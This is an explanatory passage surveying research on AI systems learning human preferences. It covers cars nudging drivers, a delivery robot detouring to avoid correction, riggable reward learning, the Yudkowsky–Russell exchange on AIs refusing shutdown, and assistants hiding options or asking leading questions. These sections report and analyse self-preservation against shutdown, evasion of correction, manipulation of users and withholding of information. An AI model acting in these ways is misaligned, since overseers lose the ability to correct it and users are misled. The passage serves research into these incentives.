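They also tested the idea in hide-and-seek, where the person being probed would rather not reveal anything. The robot seeker shows itself briefly so that the hider flees towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes next. In 30 trials with physical robots, it caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that only chased the hider took 24 more. A researcher controlled the hider and followed a set strategy, so the trials don't show how ordinary players would respond. The score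 $M$ is calculated the same way whether the robot is helping someone cook or trying to catch them, because it measures only how revealing the next action would be.

### Who pays for the test

In an assistance game, the robot shares the human's reward, so a robot with an accurate belief has a reason not to frighten the person it is studying. The car's driving reward can include a penalty for collisions, but it gives the car no reason to avoid frightening the other driver, delaying them or making them brake suddenly unless a designer adds one.

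The planner already contains a reward function for the other driver, which it uses only to predict reactions. Adding that function to the car's objective would protect distracted drivers less than attentive ones. The model represents distraction as caring less about collisions, so a crash with a distracted driver would count as less bad, even though a person looking at a phone presumably wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone else does.

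The distracted driver is also the person most likely to be hurt by the test. Suppose a nudge carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash if the driver is distracted and none if the driver is attentive, and that a crash causes a loss of 10,000. With a 10% chance of distraction, the expected harm is

$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 1.$$

A crash risk of about 1 in 10,000 per nudge amounts to about 100 crashes over a million nudges, all involving the drivers the test was meant to detect.

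Information gain does not reflect this harm. The table uses the same reactions as before and assumes the designer has included the expected harm in the driving reward. The last column gives the weight $\lambda$ below which the car would nudge, if staying in its lane would provide no information without reducing its driving reward.

| Chance that the driver is distracted | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected harm | The car nudges if $\lambda$ is below |
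|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 9 | 0.016 |

The information gain is almost the same in the first and last rows, although the harm is nine times greater in the last. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the car nudges only when distraction is unlikely, but with $\lambda = 0.01$, it nudges even when it is 90% sure that the driver isn't looking. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how much danger to other people the car will accept in exchange for information. For one bit, it will accept up to 10 units of expected harm at 0.1 and up to 100 at 0.01. A designer who adjusts $\lambda$ until the car's estimates look good may not realize that they are also changing how much harm it will risk.

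The car also estimates the harm of a nudge using the same belief about the driver that the nudge is meant to improve. If it is wrongly 99% sure that a distracted driver is attentive, it expects a harm of 0.1 from a nudge whose actual expected harm is 10. The assistant deciding whether to read its owner's papers had the same problem.

### When the test changes the answer

The belief update assumes that the hidden state stays the same during the interaction. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and suggest that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a robot probes them. Attention can change even faster. A driver might look up from a phone and brake because the car moved towards them. The car would then classify the driver as attentive, although the nudge had only made them attentive for a moment. If the car returned to its lane and merged half a minute later,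 the driver might be looking at the phone again. Whether repeated probing has a lasting effect on a person is a separate question, which also arises with recommender systems.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a similar problem inside the car. A vehicle approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, because the driver may have to take over. The driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready." The glance could mean that the driver understands the situation, or only that the driver did as asked, so a model that predicts glances accurately may be a poor guide to whether drivers can take control. Feng calls for research that separates behavior a prompt reveals from behavior it induces, and for tests of prediction models on interaction styles absent from their training data.

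Feng also proposes a stricter rule than rewarding information. Under it, a question is worth asking only if it is expected to help the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time it uses. The same rule could apply to a nudge if the calculation included the other driver's attention.

### Reasons to nudge anyway

Sadigh and colleagues' car retreated from distracted drivers in all three tests, which suggests that the driving reward worked as intended. But the car infers distraction from a lack of reaction, so it has to get close enough for an attentive driver to react before it can know to back off. Retreating limits how long the danger lasts but cannot remove the initial danger.

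Human drivers also nudge, and a machine may do it more safely. Ji and colleagues asked 20 people to work out the personality of another figure in a computer game by moving around it. All 20 approached the figure, and 40% of them caused more than three collisions. The researchers' robot had no collisions in a simulated test among 30 people. But a fleet of cars would repeat the same move wherever the formula favored it, rather than making a one-off judgment as a person does.

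The best argument for probing is that learning about a driver early can prevent a worse mistake. Suppose that merging in front of a distracted driver carries a 1 in 100 risk of a crash. Merging without a test then has an expected harm of 10. If the car nudges first and calls off the merge when the driver does not slow down, it avoids merging in front of 80% of distracted drivers. The expected harm falls to 3, with 2 from the merges and 1 from the nudge. The car would also give up 17% of its merges, mostly because it would mistake attentive drivers for distracted ones.

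This argument assumes that the car would otherwise merge without knowing whether the other driver is paying attention. If it could wait for a gap large enough to be safe even with a distracted driver, nudging would add danger only to save time. The 2018 journal paper describes cars that merely stay out of everyone's way as physically safe but "defensive and opaque". Driving that way may be reasonable on a quiet road, since it leaves other drivers alone. But in heavy traffic, a safe gap may never come, and a car stranded at the end of a merging lane is itself a hazard.

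### People who never agreed to the test

Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that people may not always react well. The owner of a household robot can complain to the manufacturer, change the settings or switch the robot off, but, as Feng observes, road users outside a vehicle often have no established relationship with it. The driver in the next lane has not bought the car or agreed to its terms, and may never learn that the nudge was a test.

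Ji and colleagues have some evidence about how probing feels to people. Twenty adult volunteers steered a figure through a simulated crowd, without knowing that one of the other figures might be a robot studying them. Afterwards, 80% said they had noticed no unacceptable behavior. This is weaker evidence than the researchers claim when they take it as proof that the method can keep people comfortable. They had reduced the robot's tendency to interact beforehand, the task was only a game, and the question was about every figure in the crowd. Even so, one in five participants did not say that all the figures had behaved acceptably.

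In a later study with autistic and non-autistic participants, the same team added a limit on probing. The weight on information gain becomes

$$w_{\text{active}} = \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{m}{\tilde m}\right),$$

where $m$ rises by 2 for every time step the robot spends close to the person and falls by 0.3, but never below zero, for every step it spends further away. Once $m$ reaches the limit $\tilde m$, the robot stops seeking information altogether. None of the seven autistic participants became impatient or had an emotional outburst. Two of them rarely moved to avoid other figures in the game, and their guardians said that they behaved the same way in daily life, so a robot that relied on people to get out of its way would be riskier for them.

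Such a limit reduces how much one robot can bother one person, and a designer can add it without knowing what that person wants. But it does not give the person a way to refuse. Each car would also keep its own count, so a driver who passed 20 such cars on a highway could face 20 tests.

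## Agents that avoid an answer or choose whom to ask

Sadigh and colleagues' car moved closer to people to learn about them, but a machine that is still learning what someone wants can also have a reason to avoid that person. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A robot has to deliver an item from a store. Based on what it has seen of the user, it is 60% confident that the item should go to the user's home and 40% confident that it should go to the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1, and delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. One route to the home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot making a mistake, the user will tell it, and the robot will understand.

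### Paying to avoid a correction

Christiano first gives the robot a simple procedure. It finds the goal that best explains the user's past behavior, then does whatever best achieves that goal. At the moment its goal is home delivery. If it stays away from the restaurant, it delivers to the house and scores 1 by that goal. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, which scores 0. Passing the restaurant is therefore worth

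$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6,$$

and the robot will accept a detour that costs up to 0.4 to avoid the user.

Now suppose the robot treats the user's goal as fixed but unknown. If it avoids the user, it delivers to the house and is right 60% of the time, which is worth 0.6. If it passes the restaurant, it always delivers to the right place, which is worth 1. This robot will therefore give up as much as 0.4 in value for the user to see it.

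The two amounts are equal because each is the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong. The less sure the first robot is, the more value it will give up to avoid the person who could correct it. If it takes a detour that reduces the value by 0.3, the user gets 0.3 on average from a delivery that could have been worth 1.

Tracking the uncertainty does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the robot maximizes a weighted sum of the two goals, using its current confidence in each as the weights. Home delivery then scores 0.6 and office delivery 0.4. Avoiding the user scores 0.6, while passing the restaurant has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot will still take a detour that lowers its score by up to 0.08, because it scores an office delivery using the weights it had before the user spoke.

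Christiano considers two quick fixes and finds that neither works. If the robot ignores feedback, it has no reason to avoid a conversation, but it will keep going to the house even if the user protests, and it will still take the detour if the user might switch it off. If it ignores the possibility that its goal may change, it no longer avoids the user, but it doesn't seek the user out either, and in some situations it would go around in circles forever.

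*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem that an agent that updates its values as it acts is also selecting the values it will come to have. Armstrong suggests picturing such an agent as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to determine the values of the next. Each agent judges its successor by its own values, so it has a motive to interfere with what the successor learns.

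### Two remedies

Christiano's first remedy is to have the robot learn preferences about process as well as outcomes. If the user were asked whether the robot should avoid them to escape correction, they would obviously say no. The robot can predict that answer just as it predicts where the user wants parcels. Christiano notes that the robot is then no longer learning strictly human values, since people have no fundamental interest in a robot's decision procedure. The learned "values" work more like robust instructions. The robot may still calculate the value of information, because a sensible user would want it to.

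The second remedy is to define the goal indirectly and never change the definition. Christiano takes the idea from Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 that an agent could learn what to value by treating it as uncertain. Let $\theta$ be the user's goal, $U_\theta$ the score it gives to an outcome, and $h$ everything the robot has observed. The simple robot and the indirect one maximize the expected values of

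$$\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h_{\text{now}})\,U_\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h_{\text{end}})\,U_\theta .$$

The second robot differs only in that it scores its actions using what it will believe once it has seen all the evidence. If the user says "office", the office delivery scores 1. Scoring actions this way reproduces the ordinary value of information, and the assistance game builds in the same idea by fixing $\theta$ at the start.

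Christiano finds this remedy more attractive in principle but harder to apply, because no realistic robot can compute its beliefs about every possible goal. Process preferences seem more ad hoc to him, but they suit a machine that has limited memory and reasons approximately. He thinks both are viable and a designer needs at least one, and he does not see the problem as a serious obstacle to value learning.

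### When the agent can choose its goal

The indirect definition works if the robot treats the user's words as evidence of a goal that already exists. If the words determine the goal, a robot that plans ahead has a reason to influence what the user says.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this with the example of a child who asks either their mother or their father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child then adopts the reward function that matches the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at, so becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor gives only 1 under the doctor reward function.

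The paper defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from beliefs about which world $\mu$ the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Each possible world then has its own fixed probabilities for which reward function is correct, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which world it is in.

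Unriggability is a weaker condition than uninfluenceability. A process is unriggable if, at every point, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does next, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent cannot choose which way its beliefs about a fixed fact will move on average. But an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

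Whether the child's process is riggable depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | Type of process | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Leaves the odds at 50–50 but changes the career if the parents disagree |
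| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Determines the career |

In the last row, the child learns nothing from the conversation. In the middle row, the child has no reason to favor either parent, but when the parents disagree, there is no fact about which career is correct until the child asks one of them.

Another example from Armstrong and colleagues shows that an agent can have a reason to manipulate a process even when the process is unriggable. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The chance of ending up with the reward function for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent would beat its opponent only 10% of the time and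 can always lose on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 1. The agent therefore swaps and tries to lose, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process produces the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behavior. The new process's reward functions can be strange, though. For the middle row of the table, a world in which both parents say banker gets a reward function of 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's. An agent that knew it was in that world would be rewarded partly for scoring low on the doctor's reward function.

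### Accepting a loss under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career turns out to be right.

| | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function | Reward function the child adopts |
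|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. But the child expects to judge asking the mother as a banker and asking the father as a doctor, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. It would still ask her at any cost up to 9.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. If the process is riggable, there is always a way to reassign reward functions to its possible conclusions so that the best policy accepts one. In the example the loss falls on the child, but it could also fall on the parent. An agent that accepts a loss by every reward function it is considering will also accept harm to people that all of those functions penalize.

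### Two agents on a small grid

To demonstrate these incentives, the researchers turned the career example into a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with a pile of money directly above it, a stethoscope directly below, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker reward function gives 10 for collecting the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for collecting the stethoscope. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent has asked someone, it scores outcomes by the average of the two reward functions.

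The researchers compared a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the correct career is whatever the mother would say. Both learned by trial and error, with 1,000 training runs for each setup. The table gives the rewards of the agents' learned policies. The mother's answer sets the true reward.

| What the agent expects | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
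|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, truly gets −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father: expects 5.2, truly gets 2.45 | Walks to the mother: 5.0 |
| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

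In the first row, the standard agent asks a question whose answer it can already predict, because it becomes a banker only if it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids a question for the same reason. It can predict that both parents would say doctor, but until one of them says so, it still gets half credit for the money. Although this agent looks ahead to its future reward function, as Christiano's indirect definition requires, it still behaves like the delivery robot that took a detour.

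These results follow from the rules of the grid, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often such behavior occurs in practice. The true scores also depend on the researchers' choice of the mother as the authority. If the father were right, the counterfactual agent would be the one making mistakes.

In larger systems, what a machine can predict may also differ from what it aims for. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model may correctly predict that people would disapprove of an action, but its training steers it towards a reward estimated from human ratings. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to make the model aim for what it predicts people would approve of instead. Dragan adds that a capable model in this position has an incentive to hide what it is doing.

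### Asking what someone would have said

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function on a note placed in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that function. If the agent is told to maximize whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it is told to maximize the function that would have been there an hour from now had nobody switched the agent on, it again gains nothing by writing its own note.

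The same approach works for any learning process. The designer chooses a default policy, such as "walk to the mother and ask", and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{default policy}, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

The right-hand side depends on the world and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

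This remedy moves the choice of whom to ask from the agent to the designer. If the designer chooses a bad default policy, the agent gets a bad goal and has no reason to depart from it. The remedy also limits later corrections, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certain to be riggable. The designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But designers make an agent uncertain about human goals so that they don't have to get everything right at the start.

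Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't prevent an agent from learning in harmful ways. The counterfactual agent has no reason to change what the mother would say, but it still has reason to find out. If her diary reveals her opinion and her house is closer than her office, the agent would read the diary because the walk is shorter. The indirect delivery robot would likewise accept a loss of up to 0.4 to get the user's answer by any method, unless its goals already counted the harm that method caused.

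### Are the most informative questions manipulative?

Some designers would have a machine ask people the questions with the highest value of information. Alignment researchers have argued online about whether this approach rewards manipulation.

Those who think it does point out that questions can steer people. Suppose some sequence of questions would end with a person asking to spend the rest of their life in drugged contentment. A machine could satisfy that request completely and with little effort, so it would rate those questions as extremely valuable and have a reason to look for them. The career example has the same structure, since the mother's advice is worth more to the machine than the father's only because it leads to an easier goal.

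Their opponents reply that a question is not informative if the machine can predict the answer. A Bayesian's belief before asking must equal the average of its possible beliefs afterwards:

$$b(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_Y\big[b(\theta \mid Y)\big].$$

If the machine expected the answers to a series of questions to convince it that the person wants drugged contentment, it should already be convinced. If it thinks this very unlikely, the question is hardly worth asking. If it is seriously unsure, people would want it to ask before acting. In the remaining case, the machine is already confident and wrong, and the defenders concede that their proposal fails.

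This reply is correct for a machine that treats answers as evidence, but the critics worry about one that treats an answer as an endorsement. The standard agent on the grid, for example, walked to the mother to hear something it already knew. The equation rules out riggable learning, but the agent in the chess example satisfies the equation and still gains by reversing its goal.

The reply also relies on the machine's model of how people answer. In the box-of-papers example, the owner wants the papers shredded with probability 0.6, and wrongly shredding them is a loss of 10. The assistant can ask a neutral question, which everyone answers truthfully, or a leading one ("You don't need these old papers, do you?"). If half of the owners who want to keep their papers agree with the leading question anyway, then 80% of all owners agree, but a quarter of those who agree want the papers kept.

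| What the assistant believes about the leading question | Value it expects from the leading question | Value it expects from the neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers truthfully | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% will agree, and agreement settles the matter | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 80% will agree, but a quarter of them want the papers kept | 0 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the assistant satisfies the equation by its own calculations. It expects to be told to shred 60% of the time and believes the answer it gets. It actually hears "shred" 80% of the time, so its average confidence that the owner wants the papers gone rises from 0.6 to 0.8. It has no motive to manipulate anyone, but it sees no difference between the questions, so it will ask the leading one if that saves a second. The actual average result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.4, which is worse than leaving the box alone.

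In the second row, the case the critics fear, the assistant has learned from experience how people respond to the leading question but still treats their agreement as correct by definition. It therefore prefers the leading question because it leads people to agree, and better predictions would make it more manipulative. A perfect Bayesian could not hold both beliefs about people's replies, but a designer could easily produce the combination by training one part of a system to predict replies and another to count those replies as the measure of success.

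In the third row, the assistant also understands why people agree, so the leading question becomes worthless to it. The defenders' argument therefore holds if the human model is right about both what answers mean and how often people give them. Learning what answers mean is much harder, because the assistant can count replies but cannot look up what each owner really wanted.

Dragan makes a similar distinction. A machine that stays uncertain about the reward function can avoid jumping to conclusions from accidental patterns, such as a user liking an answer that happened to contain emojis. But if the feedback is systematically biased, the machine will infer the wrong goal despite its uncertainty. In one of Dragan's hypothetical examples, someone asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant persuades them that they would rather eat somewhere else, books a table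 there, and gets a thumbs-up.

The critics also argue that when a machine asks about someone's preferences, the machine learns about the person, the person learns about themselves, and the person may form a new preference. They see no clear line between manipulating people and helping them work out what they want. If the answer creates part of the preference, there is no earlier fact for an uninfluenceable process to learn. The defenders would have the machine act on its current best guess and accept whatever changes people make, without forecasting how its questions might change them. Without those forecasts, the machine cannot deliberately exploit or avoid these effects.

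### When there is nothing left to learn

The robot in the off-switch game defers to a human because it expects to learn from the human's decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that such an agent will stop deferring once it has learned all it can, a problem he calls fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and relays a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose center at Berkeley developed the assistance game.

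The article illustrates the case for expecting an uncertain machine to defer with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If complete success is worth 1, then guessing between the other two theories is worth 0.5, and so is making half of each. If the AI lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want without it and achieve some share $c$ of what it could have achieved by knowing the right theory. It should therefore accept being switched off whenever $c$ is above 0.5. With a thousand equally likely theories, a guess would be worth only 0.001, so even a very small $c$ would be enough.

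Yudkowsky's objection adds another option. The AI can refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. If the learning and the resistance together cost $k$, this option is worth $1-k$, and the AI accepts being switched off only if

$$k > 1 - c.$$

With $c = 0.7$, the AI will resist whenever it gives up less than 0.3 by doing so. Making the AI more uncertain now helps only by increasing how much it must give up to learn.

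The value of $c$ may be higher than this suggests, because people who switch off one AI can repair it and try again. The AI should therefore not compare itself with people working unaided. Some defenders of assistance games also ask what is wrong with the AI refusing to be switched off if it correctly believes staying on would serve people better.

All of the AI's theories about what people want might be mistaken. In the article's version, people want neither paperclips nor staples. The AI asks for their favorite color, learns that it is red, and then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. It learned everything its theories allowed it to learn, but none of those theories included what people really wanted.

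Russell objects that this example depends on giving every reasonable human goal a probability of zero, which nobody should do. A machine with a broad set of theories would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that if its final goal were slightly wrong, and people got only 99.9% of what was possible, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people now know how to write down would leave the machine with a goal far from human values, and that maximizing this goal would destroy everything people care about. He accepts that a machine with a perfect rule would do the right thing, but says that even this machine would not let anyone switch it off or edit the rule.

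Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side but says the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9% measures how good the results are rather than how much of the goal the designers got right. A small omission from the goal can have large effects, as with the household assistant that read its owner's private papers because its goal lacked only privacy.

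Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about when the AI would stop deferring. Russell expects caution to last as long as there is something to learn. Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops looking for evidence when it would lose more than it gains by continuing, even if it is still uncertain. He adds that the machine can predict this point, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off long before then.

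In Yudkowsky's argument, the harm comes from what the AI does with the goal it has inferred, after it has gathered information. He says in the exchange that the AI's better course is to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then act on it. This comes close to describing invasive ways of learning, since an AI seeking all the available information might not stop at asking questions. But he does not say how the AI would extract the information, or claim that extracting it would itself do harm.

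Russell points out that "do nothing, keep observing" is also an action, and that people may object to it, for example because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. The logic of the off-switch game then applies to observing. Suppose observing is worth 1 if people don't mind it and −10 if they do. A machine that thinks there is a 5% chance they will mind expects to gain 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by letting them stop it. Russell says Yudkowsky's argument works only if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. But a machine that is wrongly certain that observing is harmless expects to gain nothing by letting people stop it, and will act as though it had that guarantee.

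The preferences about process that Christiano describes still matter when the machine has nothing left to learn. If a robot has learned that people want to be able to correct it, that preference still counts once the robot has no more questions about parcels. The same method could cover how the robot learns, since most people would say no if asked whether a robot should read their diary to find out where they want a parcel. But the robot has to predict that answer correctly without reading the diary.

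## An assistant that hides information to learn what its user prefers

An assistant that controls what its user sees can learn her preferences by showing her a false choice and watching what she picks. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant with exactly its user's goals can have reason to do this.

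### What counts as interference

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world, and only the user's goal $\theta$ is hidden. In a partially observable assistance game, each player instead receives an observation. The probability of each pair of observations depends on the new state and on the actions both players just took, so the assistant's actions can affect what the user sees as well as what happens.

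One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the first from the second. For example, an exact temperature is more informative than "above freezing". An action interferes with the user's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the user a more informative signal, whatever she was doing. This definition excludes cases where the assistant hides something as a by-product of useful work.

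An assistant often has no reason to interfere. In one of the paper's examples, it tries to install software on a remote machine, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. The machine keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on, which exposes its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings. Earlier research found that such training can reward a model for hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't, the two can always do as well as possible without interference.

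### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

The first incentive appears when the assistant knows something the user doesn't. A user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors. The assistant can see which versions work with the rest of her software, but it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. A compatible version is worth 1 to her and any other is worth 0. If five versions are available and one is compatible, a user with the full list has a 20% chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, she is certain to choose the right one.

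Each removal counts as interference, and every optimal pair of strategies in this game requires it. Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with the theorem that free information never has negative value by applying the definition of interference to the assistant's whole policy instead of to single actions. A user loses information if she knows only that the assistant removed some versions, but she gains information if she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible ones, because she can then infer that the remaining versions work.

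With interference defined this way, they prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of strategies without it. The proof resembles the one showing that more information can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. If an optimal assistant interferes, its policy can be replaced with a more informative one. The user can then blur the extra detail herself and act as she would have before, so the new pair does as well as the old one. The proof works only if the user knows the assistant's policy and adjusts her own to it.

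The incentive to remove versions also disappears if the assistant can send the user messages. The theorem assumes that messages take no effort and that she understands them. The researchers expect both assumptions to fail at times, because reading takes effort, and people and machines misunderstand each other.

### A false choice as a query

In the CUDA example, the assistant had information to convey to the user. Interference can also serve as a query about the user's preferences when her ordinary choices don't reveal them.

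In the paper's example, the user picks one of two machines on a computing cluster to run a job. Each machine is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, and the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Her preferred kind is worth 1 in her own choice and 10 in the assistant's, and the other kind is worth 0.

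Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one from each maker. If the assistant shows her the true list, she picks the maker she likes, and the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. If it labels one of them as a GPU machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters later. But she has now picked without regard to the maker, so she gets the CPU she likes only half the time. The paper does not give odds for her preferences. If all combinations are equally likely, the averages are as follows:

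| What happens | Her job now | The later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True list, and she picks the maker she likes | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False GPU label | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True list, and she picks by a prearranged code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True list, and the assistant asks her at a cost of $c$ | 1 | 10 | $11-c$ |

Like the robot car's nudge, the false label creates a situation where two kinds of people would act differently. If the assistant believes with probability $p$ that she prefers GPUs, the usual formula gives a value of information of $10\min(p,1-p)$. The loss from using the false label is 0.5, so the assistant will use it unless it is already at least 95% sure which she prefers. The label doesn't change her preference, so the assistant is not rigging what it learns.

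The code in the third row explains why a user who acts optimally removes the incentive. She and the assistant could agree that when both machines are CPU machines, she will pick the first if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. The assistant then learns just as much from a true list. But this user has to choose a machine she likes less to send a message, using a convention that nobody is likely to have set up. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They say a user "acts naively" if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice won't affect the state of the world. In this example, every optimal pair of strategies has either a user who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes, and the interference remains even when the definition covers the assistant's whole policy.

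The user needs a channel for telling the assistant what she prefers, because the missing information is in her head. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help. With channels in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which she acts naively, taking what she sees at face value, and is right to do so.

The fourth row shows that asking is better than the false label whenever a question reduces the user's utility by less than 0.5, half the value of getting the right machine for one job. The researchers agree that asking is reasonable for a single decision, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden. If each decision depends on a different preference, however, the assistant needs a new false choice each time, and each of those also reduces the user's utility. Having many decisions therefore favors interference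 only if a false choice reduces her utility less than a question does.

### Hiding details to prevent mistakes

The remaining incentive to hide information comes from human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is always worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which lists the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting.

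A user who always picked the setting with the higher expected value would do equally well with the summary or the full page. The paper instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of error in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected value}}$, so people err more when less is at stake. With $\beta = 1$ and the full page, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the settings differ in value by 1 and about 0.1% of the time when they differ by 7. With the summary, she always sees an expected difference of 4 and errs 1.8% of the time. She gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the full page, so the assistant withholds the details.

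The result in this example comes from the assumption that people are careless when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain it by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but length does not appear in the formula, and a single line stating the exact values would produce the same errors as the full page. The result reverses for very error-prone users. With $\beta = 0.1$, the full page is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because such a user benefits most from being told when the stakes are high.

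The researchers studied both these incentives together in a simulated game. A user chooses among five products, each with one quality that she can see and another that she can't. Both are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the product is worth their sum. The assistant sees the second quality for some of the products and can hide a fixed number of products from her. The best products to hide are those with the lowest second quality, counting it as 0.5 when the assistant can't see it. She then chooses among the rest by what she can see, with some error.

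They ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. At the extremes of error, the averages follow directly from the rules:

| User, and what the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random; assistant sees 2 qualities | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Never errs; assistant sees none | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Never errs; assistant sees 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
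| Never errs; assistant sees all 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

The simulations show the same pattern. With a user who chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide everything except one product, which amounts to choosing for her. With a careful user, it should hide more products the more it knows, but hiding too many wastes what she knows. The assistant gains at most 0.09 by hiding products from a user who never errs, and if it could tell her the qualities it sees, it wouldn't need to hide any. The game doesn't test interference as a query, which the researchers leave to future work. It also doesn't include real people, who might notice that products are missing.

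### The off switch when each side knows something different

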